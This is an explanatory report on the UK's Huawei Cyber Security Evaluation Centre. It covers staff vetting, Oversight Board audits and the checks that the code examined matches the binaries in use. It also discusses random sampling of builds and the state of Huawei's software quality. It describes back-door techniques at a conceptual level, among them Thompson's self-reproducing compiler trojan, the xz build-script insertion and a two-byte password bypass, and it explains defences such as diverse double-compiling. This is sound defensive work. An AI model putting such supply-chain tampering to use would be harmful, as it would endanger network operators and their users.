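Everyone at HCSEC needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, sponsored the checks, so Huawei could not staff the laboratory with people the government distrusted. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, typically after six months. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* mentions three recruits who failed the checks after starting work and had to leave.

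Few people can analyse telephone equipment at this level, and HCSEC could hire only British nationals who were willing to undergo vetting and work in Banbury. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting.

A clearance also doesn't stop an employer from pressuring staff through their pay. The first independence audit found that Huawei's British managers had been calculating the examiners' bonuses and telling HCSEC's management only after issuing them. HCSEC's managers later took over bonus decisions for their staff, but the chief executive of Huawei UK still set the managing director's bonus, which was a large part of the managing director's pay. The auditors warned in 2016 that the chief executive could use this bonus to influence the centre. The HCSEC Oversight Board considered the risk and accepted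 it as reasonable, a surprisingly lenient decision given that the managing director had the most power over the centre.

GCHQ led the selection of senior staff, but the decision had to be unanimous, so Huawei could reject a candidate but not impose one. When the first managing director, a GCHQ veteran of 40 years, prepared to retire, Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ agreed to it. Two GCHQ officials and Huawei's global cyber security officer interviewed three candidates. They chose David Pollington of Microsoft, who then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified his appointment.

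### Who chooses what to test

Under Common Criteria, the maker decides which part of its product the laboratory will examine. At HCSEC, the centre, the operators and the NCSC set priorities together each year, and one of the NCSC's technical directors approved the resulting programme. Huawei therefore could not steer the examiners towards its best work, and no single operator could fill the programme with reviews of its own purchases.

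From 2015, Huawei's products were ranked by how widely British networks used them, how much harm a compromise could do, and how easily an attacker could reach them. The same formula could have been used for any supplier. Mobile base-station equipment ranked as particularly high risk.

The programme also showed which products each operator planned to launch, so the full Oversight Board, which included people from BT and Vodafone, did not normally see the details. In 2016 the auditors noticed that the Board might therefore be unable to tell if Huawei pressed HCSEC to change the programme. The NCSC's approval provided some protection because it came from outside the company.

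Once examiners had chosen a product, Huawei was supposed to deliver software within 15 working days of a request and hardware within 21 weeks. A supplier could deliberately deliver late to postpone an awkward test, and this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay. In 2015, one delivery of Huawei hardware was late because of customs.

### Who receives the results

HCSEC sent its reports in encrypted form directly to the operators and GCHQ, so Huawei's headquarters could not soften them first. In 2015 GCHQ carelessly let its encryption key expire, and from 1 July to 20 November it could not receive the reports electronically. The operators still received theirs, and HCSEC raised the most serious problems with GCHQ directly, but during that time the government lacked one of its ways of detecting tampering with the centre's work.

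Huawei also received the findings, because its engineers had to repair the flaws. Its incident response team in Shenzhen became responsible for warning other British operators that might have the same problem, after agreeing the wording with HCSEC. This probably made repairs faster, but it also gave Huawei a list of weaknesses in networks that had not yet installed the repair, which a government with power over the company could demand.

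HCSEC also could not stop an operator from installing a product. It reported its findings, which operators were supposed to weigh alongside their other business risks. One operator went ahead with a new system for handling text messages despite problems with the system's evaluation, on the expectation that it would later upgrade to a version HCSEC could examine. The operator had not upgraded by the time of the 2018 report.

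### What the public can read

The Oversight Board reported each year to the National Security Adviser, who passed the report to ministers and to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The government also published it. Publication made bad findings harder for officials to ignore, and gave other governments and operators outside the scheme some idea of the quality of Huawei's engineering. The Board said repeatedly that it did not need a secret annex.

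Readers still had to take much on trust. Evaluations of particular products went only to the parties concerned, and the Board's rules made the full audit reports confidential. In 2016 the Board also withheld the Letter of Authority and the delivery agreement as commercially sensitive, so readers could not see exactly what powers Huawei had delegated.

The Board worked by consensus, but its terms of reference gave GCHQ the final decision if members disagreed. Huawei could therefore dispute a finding but not veto it. It could, however, block changes to the terms of reference, which needed written confirmation from every member.

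### How the safeguards worked in 2020

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes the arrangement after ten years of adjustment. HCSEC was budgeted for 40 staff, plus two further posts for flexibility, and ended 2020 with 39. Two people had resigned and two had joined. Three staff did not yet have Developed Vetting, one of them after more than 12 months, because the pandemic had slowed the checks. The Board said none of them had access to sensitive data.

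The accountancy firm Ernst & Young carried out the seventh annual audit of the centre's independence. It used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than auditing accounts. Huawei funded everything else, but the government sensibly paid for the audit, although the Board's chair and its Huawei deputy chair had to agree on the auditor. Ernst & Young looked at budgets, staffing, purchasing, evaluation planning, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results. It concluded that the controls meant to protect the centre from undue influence had operated effectively.

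The Board had excluded several matters from the audit, so Ernst & Young did not judge whether the overall system of governance was appropriate, how competent the examiners were, or how well they tested products. It also did not check who could enter the building or log in to the centre's computers, or whether the centre could recover from a disaster. The NCSC reviewed the examiners' competence separately, so that exclusion matters less. The exclusion of computer access is more worrying, because someone at Huawei who could read the examiners' files could undermine their work without influencing their budget.

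The auditors reported four lapses:

- HCSEC's Letter of Authority covered the year only up to 20 December, and Huawei had not issued a new one when the auditors checked. It later did so.
- Three staff lacked clearance, and HCSEC had told the NCSC about the longest delay only verbally.
- HCSEC missed most of its monthly meetings to review progress on evaluations, partly because its office had closed during the pandemic.
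- Huawei delivered six of the nine pieces of hardware HCSEC had requested after the deadline.

The Board accepted all four findings and decided that none had affected the centre's independence or its work. HCSEC staff had seen no need to complain about the late hardware, so the delays may well have been harmless. But auditors had also reported late deliveries in earlier years, and the problem remained unresolved. A deadline provides little protection against deliberate obstruction if the supplier can miss it in two cases out of three without consequences.

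The lapsed letter mattered because the managing director's authority to hire, buy and spend without asking Huawei depended on it, and the centre was without it for at least some days. An agreement that stayed in force until both sides ended it would have removed the yearly gap.

The Board reported a more serious problem outside the audit. The NCSC was supposed to have sole discretion over which products HCSEC analysed, but in 2020 a "contractual matter", arising from uncertainty about the bill that became the Telecommunications (Security) Act, limited that choice in practice. The Board published no further details. It insisted that neither contracts nor negotiations should unduly constrain the NCSC, and added that Huawei "understands the Oversight Board's position", which does not mean that Huawei agreed. The audit had given the controls a clean overall verdict in the same year, but it tested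 whether HCSEC could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. A centre can pass that test while the government loses some of its say over what the centre examines.

### The move to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited

HCSEC's ownership also exposed it to American export controls. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which generally requires companies to get a licence before supplying listed organisations with American goods, software or technology. The listing covered Huawei's British subsidiary, so the restrictions also applied to HCSEC, which was legally part of that subsidiary.

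The United States tightened the sanctions in 2020, and the HCSEC Oversight Board acknowledged that the listing had reduced the centre's productivity that year. HCSEC completed 30 reports in 2020, down from the more than 50 that the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) recorded for 2019. The pandemic probably accounts for much of the fall, because staff could do their main work only inside the secure building and lockdowns kept many of them out. It is therefore hard to tell how much the listing contributed.

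On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC transferred HCSEC to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which existed only to hold it. The new company was not on the Entity List. The Board described the transfer as the only option that would keep the centre operating. Huawei remained the indirect parent, and the controls on its influence stayed the same.

Setting up the centre as a separate company from the start would have avoided this problem, and the GCHQ-run centre that the Committee had wanted might have avoided it too. Neither would have escaped every effect of US action. The tighter sanctions also threatened to change the components in Huawei's products, which contributed to the government's decision in July 2020 to remove Huawei from 5G networks. A government that sets up a similar centre should therefore check which countries' laws could cut the examiners off from their tools,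 as well as which could affect the supplier.

### Whether a centre owned by Huawei could be independent

The creation of the Oversight Board did not resolve the Committee's 2013 objection, because Huawei still employed the examiners and paid for their laboratory. In 2020 Huawei had three seats on the Board, not counting the one held by HCSEC's managing director, and the Board's deputy chair was Ryan Ding, a member of Huawei's own board. The operators on the Board also had a conflict of interest, because they were Huawei's customers and faced large bills if the findings were bad enough to require the removal of equipment.

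Seven years of audits found no major concern about the centre's independence, which is useful evidence about the channels of influence that Ernst & Young examined. The auditors found, for example, that Huawei could reward or punish examiners through their bonuses, and HCSEC closed that channel. But the audits do not address the Committee's criticism of the system of governance, because the Board told Ernst & Young not to consider whether that system was appropriate.

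The published findings are better evidence that Huawei did not control the centre, since a centre under its control would presumably have produced flattering reports. The Board did conclude in 2015 and 2016 that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently mitigated. But in 2018 it announced that it could give only limited assurance of this, because of shortcomings in Huawei's engineering that the centre had helped to expose. In 2020 the Board was harsher, reporting that it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to fix the underlying defects. Huawei executives sat on the Board, which agreed the 2018 and 2020 reports unanimously, and other governments deciding whether to buy from the company could read them.

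These reports are strong evidence that Huawei could not suppress findings about careless engineering, but weaker evidence that it could not hide sabotage. A company could let examiners publish many ordinary mistakes and still try to keep them away from a deliberate back door. The National Security Adviser's review noted that every vulnerability HCSEC had found by 2013 could be explained as a design weakness or a coding error, which does not rule out sabotage because a well-disguised back door would look the same.

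Huawei's control over which code the laboratory received was a greater weakness than its control over the laboratory's findings. In 2017 Huawei had to resend HCSEC the source code for every product it had already submitted, because its headquarters had previously supplied only a subset. Every new package contained more code than the original. Ernst & Young's yearly audits had raised no major concern during that time. The firm could establish that the examiners were free to report whatever they found, but it was not checking whether the code in Banbury matched the software running in British networks.

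## Checking that the code examined is the code in use

HCSEC's examiners read source code, the text that programmers write. A processor follows only very simple instructions, each stored as a number, so a program called a compiler translates the source code into a long string of these numbers, called a binary. British operators installed binaries, not source code, in their telephone networks.

Suppose a programmer writes a line that means "if the password is wrong, refuse access". The compiler might translate it into one instruction that compares the entered password with the correct one, and another that jumps to the code that refuses access if they differ. The compiler usually drops the names and comments that explained the code. Specialists can still work out what a binary does, but it takes them far longer than reading the source.

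The build is the procedure that turns source code into a finished product. A script selects the source files, runs the compiler with particular settings, adds components from other companies, and packs everything into a release. One changed setting can leave out a security check or bring in a file that nobody has examined.

### Why reading the source is not enough

An examiner who has read every line of the code in Banbury may still not know what Northline's base stations are running, because the supplier may have built their binary from another copy. A dishonest supplier could put a back door only in the copy it builds from. Even an honest supplier could repair a flaw in one copy and forget the other, and an intruder on the build computer could add code without the supplier knowing.

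Matching version numbers do not show that the code examined is the code in use. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that some Huawei components had the same version number but differed significantly. HCSEC therefore needed to show binary equivalence, meaning that it could rebuild the program running in British networks from the source code it had examined.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board in 2020, HCSEC first tried to check that the code it examined was the code in use in 2011, but couldn't because Huawei was sending incomplete code. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the means to build it. The earlier examinations were still useful, since a flaw in a file that HCSEC received was probably in the product too. But finding no flaws meant much less when some of the code was missing.

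### Fixing, rebuilding and comparing

The auditors first identify exactly what they are checking by calculating a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every source file and build tool. Changing a single letter in a file changes its hash, so nobody can swap the file later without the auditors noticing. They include the tools because a different compiler, or the same compiler with different settings, would produce a different binary.

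Next, the auditors rebuild the product on a computer they control. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Huawei prepares for this. Huawei gives the auditors a system image, such as a virtual machine (a complete computer stored as a file), containing the source code, the other companies' open-source components and the build tools. It also documents the settings and any differences the auditors should expect. Most of the research team worked for Huawei, so this is the company's own account of its process.

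The auditors then compare their binary with the supplier's. They should ideally copy the supplier's binary from equipment in the network, because the supplier could send one release to the auditors and another to the operator. Asking the equipment for its own hash is weaker evidence, since compromised equipment could report the expected answer. (Customers of an AI company have a similar difficulty in confirming which model is answering them.)

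If the two hashes match, the binaries are identical and the comparison is over. If they don't, the auditors find every difference and explain it. Suppose they rebuild Northline's router software and get a file of one million bytes, the same length as the supplier's. The files differ in four places:

| Part of the file | Supplier's release | Auditors' copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time, 4 bytes | 3 March, 09:12 | 8 June, 16:40 | Harmless: the difference disappears when the auditors set their clock to 3 March, 09:12 |
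| Build folder, 12 bytes | /home/li/rtr | /audit/b/rtr | Harmless: the difference disappears when the auditors use the same folder name |
| Digital signature, 256 bytes | Present | Blank | Expected: only the supplier has the signing key, and the auditors confirm that the signature is valid |
| Password check, 2 bytes | Do nothing | If the password is wrong, jump to the refusal | Unexplained: the release fails |

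The supplier's release continues past the refusal and lets anyone in with any password. The files differ in four places totalling 274 bytes, so they are more than 99.97% identical, but changing two bytes is enough to disable the password check. The valid signature doesn't rule out such a change, because it shows only that the supplier signed this release.

### Why HCSEC accepted binaries that were not identical

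HCSEC's test required a binary that was equivalent to Huawei's release but "not necessarily identical", as the HCSEC Oversight Board put it. Two builds from the same source often differ for reasons other than tampering.

Timestamps are the simplest of these. Shi and colleagues describe a small build that writes the current time to a text file, compiles a program that displays when it was compiled, and packs both into an archive with its own timestamp. All three files change with every build, even if the source is unchanged. Compression makes this worse because one changed byte can alter much of a compressed file, so auditors have to unpack archives before comparing their contents.

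A non-deterministic compiler can produce different binaries from the same source and settings. For example, it might order the parts of a program by which parallel task finishes first. When one part moves, the instructions that jump to it need a new address, so a trivial change in order can cause thousands of differences between the binaries. An auditor looking through those differences could easily miss a two-byte change to a password check.

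Engineers can remove some differences by editing the source or the build script. They can also intercept a program's request for the time and always return the same time. Other differences have to stay, and auditors have to understand and check them. Auditors cannot reproduce the supplier's digital signature without the supplier's secret key, and giving them the key would let them sign updates in the supplier's name. Some security features place data at random memory addresses, and those addresses can end up in the finished file.

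Shi and colleagues combined these methods to raise the share of verified files in three large Huawei systems from less than half to 100%. On 2,218 packages from CentOS, a version of the Linux operating system, the share rose from 85% to 99%. However, the "verified" files include some with differences that the team explained but did not remove. The 100% figure therefore depends on those explanations being correct, and an auditor who distrusts Huawei would have to check them independently.

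A supplier could hide code in any part of a file that auditors allow to differ. For example, if auditors skip the 256 bytes of the signature without checking that those bytes are a signature, the supplier could put code there. Many open-source projects therefore aim for reproducible builds, in which anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Outsiders can then check a release by comparing hashes, without judging which differences are harmless.

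Rebuilding on different computers also helps expose an intruder who controls one of them. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google, Oracle and Red Hat now offer their own builds of open-source software. Their binaries can also differ for innocent reasons, so comparing them takes more than matching hashes. Huawei's customers did not have the source code, so they could not organise anything similar among themselves and depended on HCSEC.

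### Huawei's four pilot products

In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board called binary equivalence one of the key capabilities for long-term assurance and thought that HCSEC's early work on it showed promise. But when the NCSC and HCSEC later asked Huawei to analyse four products from different parts of its range, Huawei could not reliably rebuild any of them. The products were a broadband head end (which connects many customers' lines to the network), a 4G base station, the core of a 4G network, and optical transmission equipment.

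In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that, after a lot of work by both sides, HCSEC and Huawei could repeatedly build one product from source to match the version on general release. The Board expected the same for the other three in the first half of that year and for every remaining product by mid-2020.

A year later, no British operator had been able to install the successful version, which was for the broadband head end, because it depended on versions of other software that the operators' networks could not provide. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but HCSEC had not finished validating them. HCSEC was only beginning work on the 4G core at the end of 2018 and had postponed work on the optical equipment to 2019.

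The pilots were more useful for exposing problems in Huawei's build process. HCSEC found that many of the virtual machines used for builds started out with leftovers from earlier builds, including source code that was sometimes unrelated to the product. Engineers had installed the same tool several times on one system, and some compilers were non-deterministic or changed their output according to settings outside the source code. With a build process like this, Huawei might not know exactly what was in a release. HCSEC had already described many of these problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected at the time.

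HCSEC and the NCSC concluded that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch, and doubted that the programme was worth continuing in its existing form. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it could offer only limited assurance until the process changed. Even so, in April 2019 Huawei published a response from its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claiming that the Board's report confirmed there were no back doors in Huawei's technology (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had made the much narrower statement that it did not believe the defects HCSEC had found resulted from Chinese state interference. Examining the source code could not rule out back doors in the running binaries, because the two might not match.

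The Board had written that a modern engineering process would normally provide the link from source to binary as a side effect. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list objected, in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, that makers of operating systems and equipment software seldom achieve this, so it was unfair to apply the standard only to Huawei. That is a good defence against the charge that Huawei's engineers were unusually careless, but British operators still could not tell whether HCSEC had examined the software they were running.

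In its 2020 report, which covered 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that HCSEC had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. Huawei also committed to provide it for every official release of its network products sold in the UK from December 2020. The Board's next report also gave a figure of eight builds for 2020, but didn't make clear whether they were the same ones.

Eight builds is a small number for a supplier of Huawei's size. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of its 5G base station alone, and an auditor has to check each version separately. The NCSC also worried that Huawei was treating binary equivalence as a special project for the UK when it should have been a routine result of every build. The NCSC had no confidence that the company would continue to achieve it.

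### A compiler that adds a back door

Even a perfect match between two binaries can be misleading if the auditors used a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how this could happen in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Thompson described a compiler that recognises two programs. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the new version. The attacker then deletes the tricks from the compiler's source code and leaves the altered binary in place. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new compiler inherits the tricks from the old one.

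A check like HCSEC's would not catch this if the auditors used the supplier's own compiler. Their rebuilt binary would contain the same secret password as the release, so the hashes would match. Getting the compiler from someone else makes an attack by the supplier much harder, but Thompson's argument applies to that compiler as well. The attack can fail in practice, because the compiler must keep recognising its targets as programmers rewrite them over the years. If it fails to recognise the next version of itself, that version will not contain the malicious code.

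David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, proposed diverse double-compiling, a way to detect the attack, in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose the auditors suspect a compiler called Alpha. They have its source code and know that its binary came from compiling that source with Alpha itself. They also have an unrelated compiler, Beta.

1. They compile Alpha's source code with Beta. The new compiler should behave like an honest Alpha, but its binary will look different because Beta translates code in its own way.
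2. They use this new compiler to compile Alpha's source code again. The second result should be identical to Alpha's original binary, because both came from the same source under the same rules of translation.

If Alpha contains Thompson's tricks, they appear in the original binary but not in the second result, so the files differ. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC. The method detected the tampering in a small Lisp compiler that the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk had corrupted for his earlier work on such attacks.

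Beta only has to be free of tricks that would affect how it compiles Alpha, so an attacker would need to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Auditors can make this harder by repeating the test with a third compiler. The other assumptions are more demanding. Beta must be able to compile Alpha's source, the computers running the test must not interfere with it, and Alpha must produce the same output every time. Some tools in Huawei's build process would have failed this last condition. A match shows only that Alpha corresponds to its source code, which could itself contain a back door.

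### The xz back door

In 2024 an attacker found an easier way to slip code into a build than corrupting a compiler. The code went into xz Utils, a free set of file-compression tools that is part of most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a maintainer with the authority to publish releases.

Like most open-source projects, xz kept its source code in a public repository, where anyone could read it and see each change. But many Linux distributors built the software from a separate archive that the maintainers published with each release. In versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, Jia Tan's archives contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. Under certain conditions, the script extracted hidden code from files that looked like test data and added it to the finished binary. On some Linux systems, the program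 that handles remote logins loaded this binary, which let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, the affected versions had reached mainly test and early-release editions of Linux.

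Rebuilding from the release archive would not have exposed the back door, because the auditors would have run the same altered script and got the same binary. To find it, they would have had to compare the archive with the repository, or build from both and compare the results. Release archives often contain generated files that are not in the repository, so an extra file or a changed script attracted little attention. The hidden code was in the public repository, inside test files that people reading the source had no obvious reason to examine. Auditors therefore need to fix the version of everything that goes into the build, including scripts and test data, and examine all of it.

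### Flaws that survive a perfect match

A supplier will pass a test of binary equivalence even if the source code it gives to auditors contains a back door or ordinary programming mistakes, because the rebuilt program will contain them too. The HCSEC Oversight Board acknowledged this limit in 2019, when it wrote that linking source to binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

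When the source code is shown to match the code in use, examiners' findings about the source also apply to the equipment in the network, including unfavourable findings. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had met expectations on binary equivalence during 2020, but that the quality of its software had not improved overall.

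## Testing products, judging engineering quality and tracking repairs

About 40 people at HCSEC had to examine all the Huawei equipment in British networks that mattered to national security. There was too much code to read every line, and Huawei kept releasing new versions. So HCSEC had to choose what to test and how thoroughly, and the NCSC had to decide what the results implied about the unread code.

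### Product evaluations and solution evaluations

In a product evaluation, HCSEC tested one product by itself, usually without knowing how an operator would install it. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board described this work as fairly mechanical. The examiners used software tools to test how the product handled unexpected messages, check that it had the security features Huawei had declared, and scan its source code for common mistakes. They used product evaluations mainly for updates to equipment they had already examined and for equipment that attackers would struggle to reach. During a trial of the method, widely available scanning tools found some of the flaws, so Huawei could have found those itself before shipping.

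In a solution evaluation, the examiners built a copy of part of an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where they could, and tried to break into it. This can expose weaknesses that don't show up when each product is tested alone. For example, Northline's base stations might pass every individual test but still be easy to take over because Northline has set them to accept commands from a poorly protected management computer. The examiners chose their targets by studying the operator's design and earlier flaws, including flaws in other Huawei products that shared the same code, and adjusted their plans as they learned more. Since 2012 HCSEC had aimed to do four of these evaluations a year.

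The HCSEC Oversight Board published the output for most years:

| Year | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 4 |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 |

HCSEC finished moving into a larger building in November 2018, which helped it run copies of several operators' networks at once. It also wrote its own tools. One picked out the code that went into a finished product, since Huawei delivered far more code than that. Others searched many products for signs of the same weakness. The total for 2020, when the pandemic kept staff out of the laboratory, includes three evaluations that tried out a new kind of report.

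The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that HCSEC was meeting this aim "on average", so some products may have waited longer. A product can also change a lot in two years, and HCSEC had found by 2015 that a small change in a Huawei version number did not always mean a small change in the code. An evaluation could therefore soon be out of date. Because operators ran different versions of the same product, an evaluation of one operator's version also might not match the software another operator used.

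### Why the supplier should not be able to predict the sample

HCSEC put the most effort into equipment that could do the most harm, especially base stations. This is sensible if the worry is poor engineering, because programmers' mistakes don't depend on which products will be examined most closely. But a dishonest supplier could predict which products would get the most scrutiny and hide something in one that would get little.

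Suppose a supplier secretly alters five of the 100 builds of its software running in Northline's network. Auditors have time to compare 20 builds with the source code. If the supplier knows in advance which 20 they will check, it will alter five of the other 80, and the auditors will find nothing.

If the auditors choose at random, the first altered build has an 80 in 100 chance of escaping the check. If it does escape, 79 of the remaining 99 builds are also unchecked, so the next altered build has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that all five escape is:

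80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The auditors therefore have about a 68% chance of checking at least one altered build. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

| Assumption | Chance of finding an alteration |
|---|---|
| Five altered builds, 20 checked at random | 68% |
| Only one altered build | 20% |
| Five altered builds, but each check misses an alteration half the time | 41% |
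| Five altered builds, 45 checked | 95% |
| Five altered builds, and a new random 20 checked the next year as well | 90% |

Repeating the check helps a lot if the alterations are still there. Random checks are much less effective against a spy who needs only one altered build, so auditors should always check the most dangerous equipment and a random sample of the rest. They should also give the supplier as little notice as possible.

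HCSEC's programme was easier to predict than this. It followed the risk ranking and the operators' launch plans, and HCSEC had to ask Huawei for the software and hardware it wanted to test, so Huawei would often have known what the examiners were about to look at. Huawei had less chance to prepare for the NCSC's most revealing check of its engineering, at a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018.

### From counting flaws to judging the process

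Huawei presented its procedure for managing the software components in its products, along with some evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC then chose a component itself, OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt connections, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions. Some had known vulnerabilities, and some no longer received repairs from anyone.

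In a 2013 white paper, Huawei had claimed that its central repository let it manage outside code throughout the code's life. The search in Shanghai covered one component, OpenSSL, and its results contradicted that claim. They also suggested that the problem extended well beyond OpenSSL, because the same procedure was supposed to govern other components.

The NCSC had good reason to investigate Huawei's procedures as well as individual flaws. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, many of them serious and quite basic. Some products did not check that an incoming message would fit in the memory set aside for it, a mistake that can let an attacker take control of the program. Others crashed when they received a badly formed message, used weak encryption, or came with a standard password. Repairing only these flaws would have left undiscovered ones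 in place, and Huawei's programmers would have kept making more. Some serious vulnerabilities that HCSEC had already reported were still present in newer versions.

The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of quality, because it depends on how well the examiners search. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and the examiners find 30% of them. A year later the supplier has cut the number to 80, but better tools let the examiners find half. The count rises from 30 to 40 even though the product has improved. The number that HCSEC reported rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed this to better searching and a few very badly written components, not to a further decline in Huawei's work. The HCSEC Oversight Board added that the increase certainly did not indicate a marked improvement either.

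### Two versions of a 4G base station

A fairer way to look for improvement is to examine an older and a newer version of the same product in the same way. In June 2018 the Board asked HCSEC to do this with Huawei's 4G base station. Huawei had been trying to improve its engineering and expected the changes to be generally in place by about the time it finished the later version's code. The NCSC hoped for broad and consistent improvement, though it did not expect flawless software.

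The examiners again looked at OpenSSL, this time in the product itself. The HCSEC Oversight Board published these figures:

| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70 | 6 |
| OpenSSL versions among the full copies | 4 | 2 |
| Partial copies | 304 | 17 |
| OpenSSL versions among the partial copies | 14 | 3 |
| OpenSSL versions found as small fragments | 10 | 10 |

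Extra copies are dangerous because a flaw in OpenSSL has to be repaired in every copy that contains it. Huawei's engineers would have had to track 374 full and partial copies in the earlier version and 23 in the later one. This big improvement shows that Huawei could clean up its code when it tried.

But the later version still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. The OpenSSL fragments and the OpenSSL files that Huawei's engineers had modified were still scattered through the product, and an ordinary OpenSSL update would probably miss both. The Board gave no such count for the earlier version, so it is unclear whether the number had fallen. It also did not say whether an attacker could reach all 10 vulnerabilities, and some might have been in parts of OpenSSL that the base station never used.

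HCSEC also checked whether Huawei's programmers followed the company's own rules for handling memory, which had been mandatory since 2013. Programs constantly copy data from one place in memory to another. The unsafe copying functions don't check whether the data will fit at the destination, so a long message can overwrite something else. The safe versions require the programmer to state how much room there is and won't copy more than that.

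The examiners counted safe and unsafe function calls in the finished program on a circuit board that handles external communication. About 11% of direct calls to general memory-copying functions used unsafe versions (over 600 unsafe calls and over 5,000 safe ones). The unsafe share was about 22% for functions that copy text and about 9% for functions that assemble text from several pieces.

The percentages show that Huawei was not enforcing its own rule in a part of the product that an attacker's messages would reach first. They do not measure how many ways there were to break into the base station, because an unsafe call may not be a vulnerability if the programmer has already checked the length of the message. They also cover just one board in one product. HCSEC examined only Huawei's equipment, so its figures cannot show whether a rival's base station would have done better.

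In some places in the source code, Huawei's programmers had redefined a safe function so that the compiler would replace it with an unsafe one. Anyone reading the code would see the safe name, but the running program would have no protection. In other places they called a safe function but gave it the length of the message as the amount of room available, so its size check would pass for every message. A count of the functions in the finished program would include these calls among the safe ones, so the published percentages may understate the problem.

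The Board suggested that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Programmers under pressure to remove forbidden functions might well do this without intending sabotage. But hiding the functions makes a supplier's own statistics hard to trust, because a search of the source code for forbidden names would show progress where there was none. HCSEC partly avoided this problem by counting functions in the finished program.

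HCSEC analysed the base station again in 2019, along with a broadband product called the MA5800. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei had fixed the specific problems described in the earlier quality reports and improved on some measures, but its programmers were still breaking the company's coding rules.

### A repair that added a new problem

In 2019, HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed access equipment, which connects homes and offices to broadband networks. The vulnerabilities were in the code that handles messages from users, so an attacker might have been able to reach them through an ordinary customer's connection. Operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called extraordinary action to limit the danger.

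HCSEC normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, HCSEC could withhold the full details from Huawei while the British side prepared. It did this during 2019, although the Board did not say which flaw it was. Such a delay makes it less likely that someone will exploit the flaw before operators are ready, but it also postpones the repair, because only Huawei can rewrite the code.

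Huawei patched the fixed access equipment by the agreed deadline. However, the patch added a command that let an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, switch off the extra layers of protection meant to limit the damage from any remaining flaw. If HCSEC had closed the case when Huawei delivered the patch, the operators would have had a new serious problem in place of the old one.

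The NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite the message-handling code completely and redesign the product's security. In 2019 Huawei changed a lot of the code but did not fully rewrite it. It rewrote more in 2020, and HCSEC examined the result. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had repaired all the vulnerabilities in this group.

### Replacing an outdated operating system

Some repairs require engineers to visit equipment all over the country. In September 2017, staff from the NCSC, HCSEC and the operators travelled to Shenzhen to discuss Huawei's source code and builds. While reviewing that work, the NCSC noticed that Huawei was not properly controlling some security-critical software from outside suppliers. One was an old operating system that ran on circuit boards in many products. Its maker would stop supporting it in 2020, but Huawei had promised to support many of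 the products for longer.

The system's design was also out of date. All its programs shared one area of memory, so an attacker who broke into any of them could take over the others. Huawei bought extended support from the maker, which would provide repairs for newly discovered flaws but not change the shared memory. In 2018 the Board and the operators decided that British networks could not rely on the system in the long term.

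Replacing the old operating system had its own risks. Huawei proposed to move the products to its own system, based on Linux. But programs written for the old system might not work properly on one that isolated them from each other, and some boards would need new hardware. The NCSC was also unsure whether Huawei would maintain its own system well, and in 2019 it concluded that the company's plans for doing so were not sustainable. Operators had to choose between a system with known weaknesses and one that Huawei might later neglect in the same way.

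Work in the networks did not begin until 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei for failing to match the component's life to the product's, for not noticing the mismatch, and for reacting slowly once the NCSC pointed it out. The US sanctions then made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old system.

By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. The HCSEC Oversight Board described what had happened to all of them by the end of the following year:

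| Condition of the boards at the end of 2020 | Share |
|---|---|
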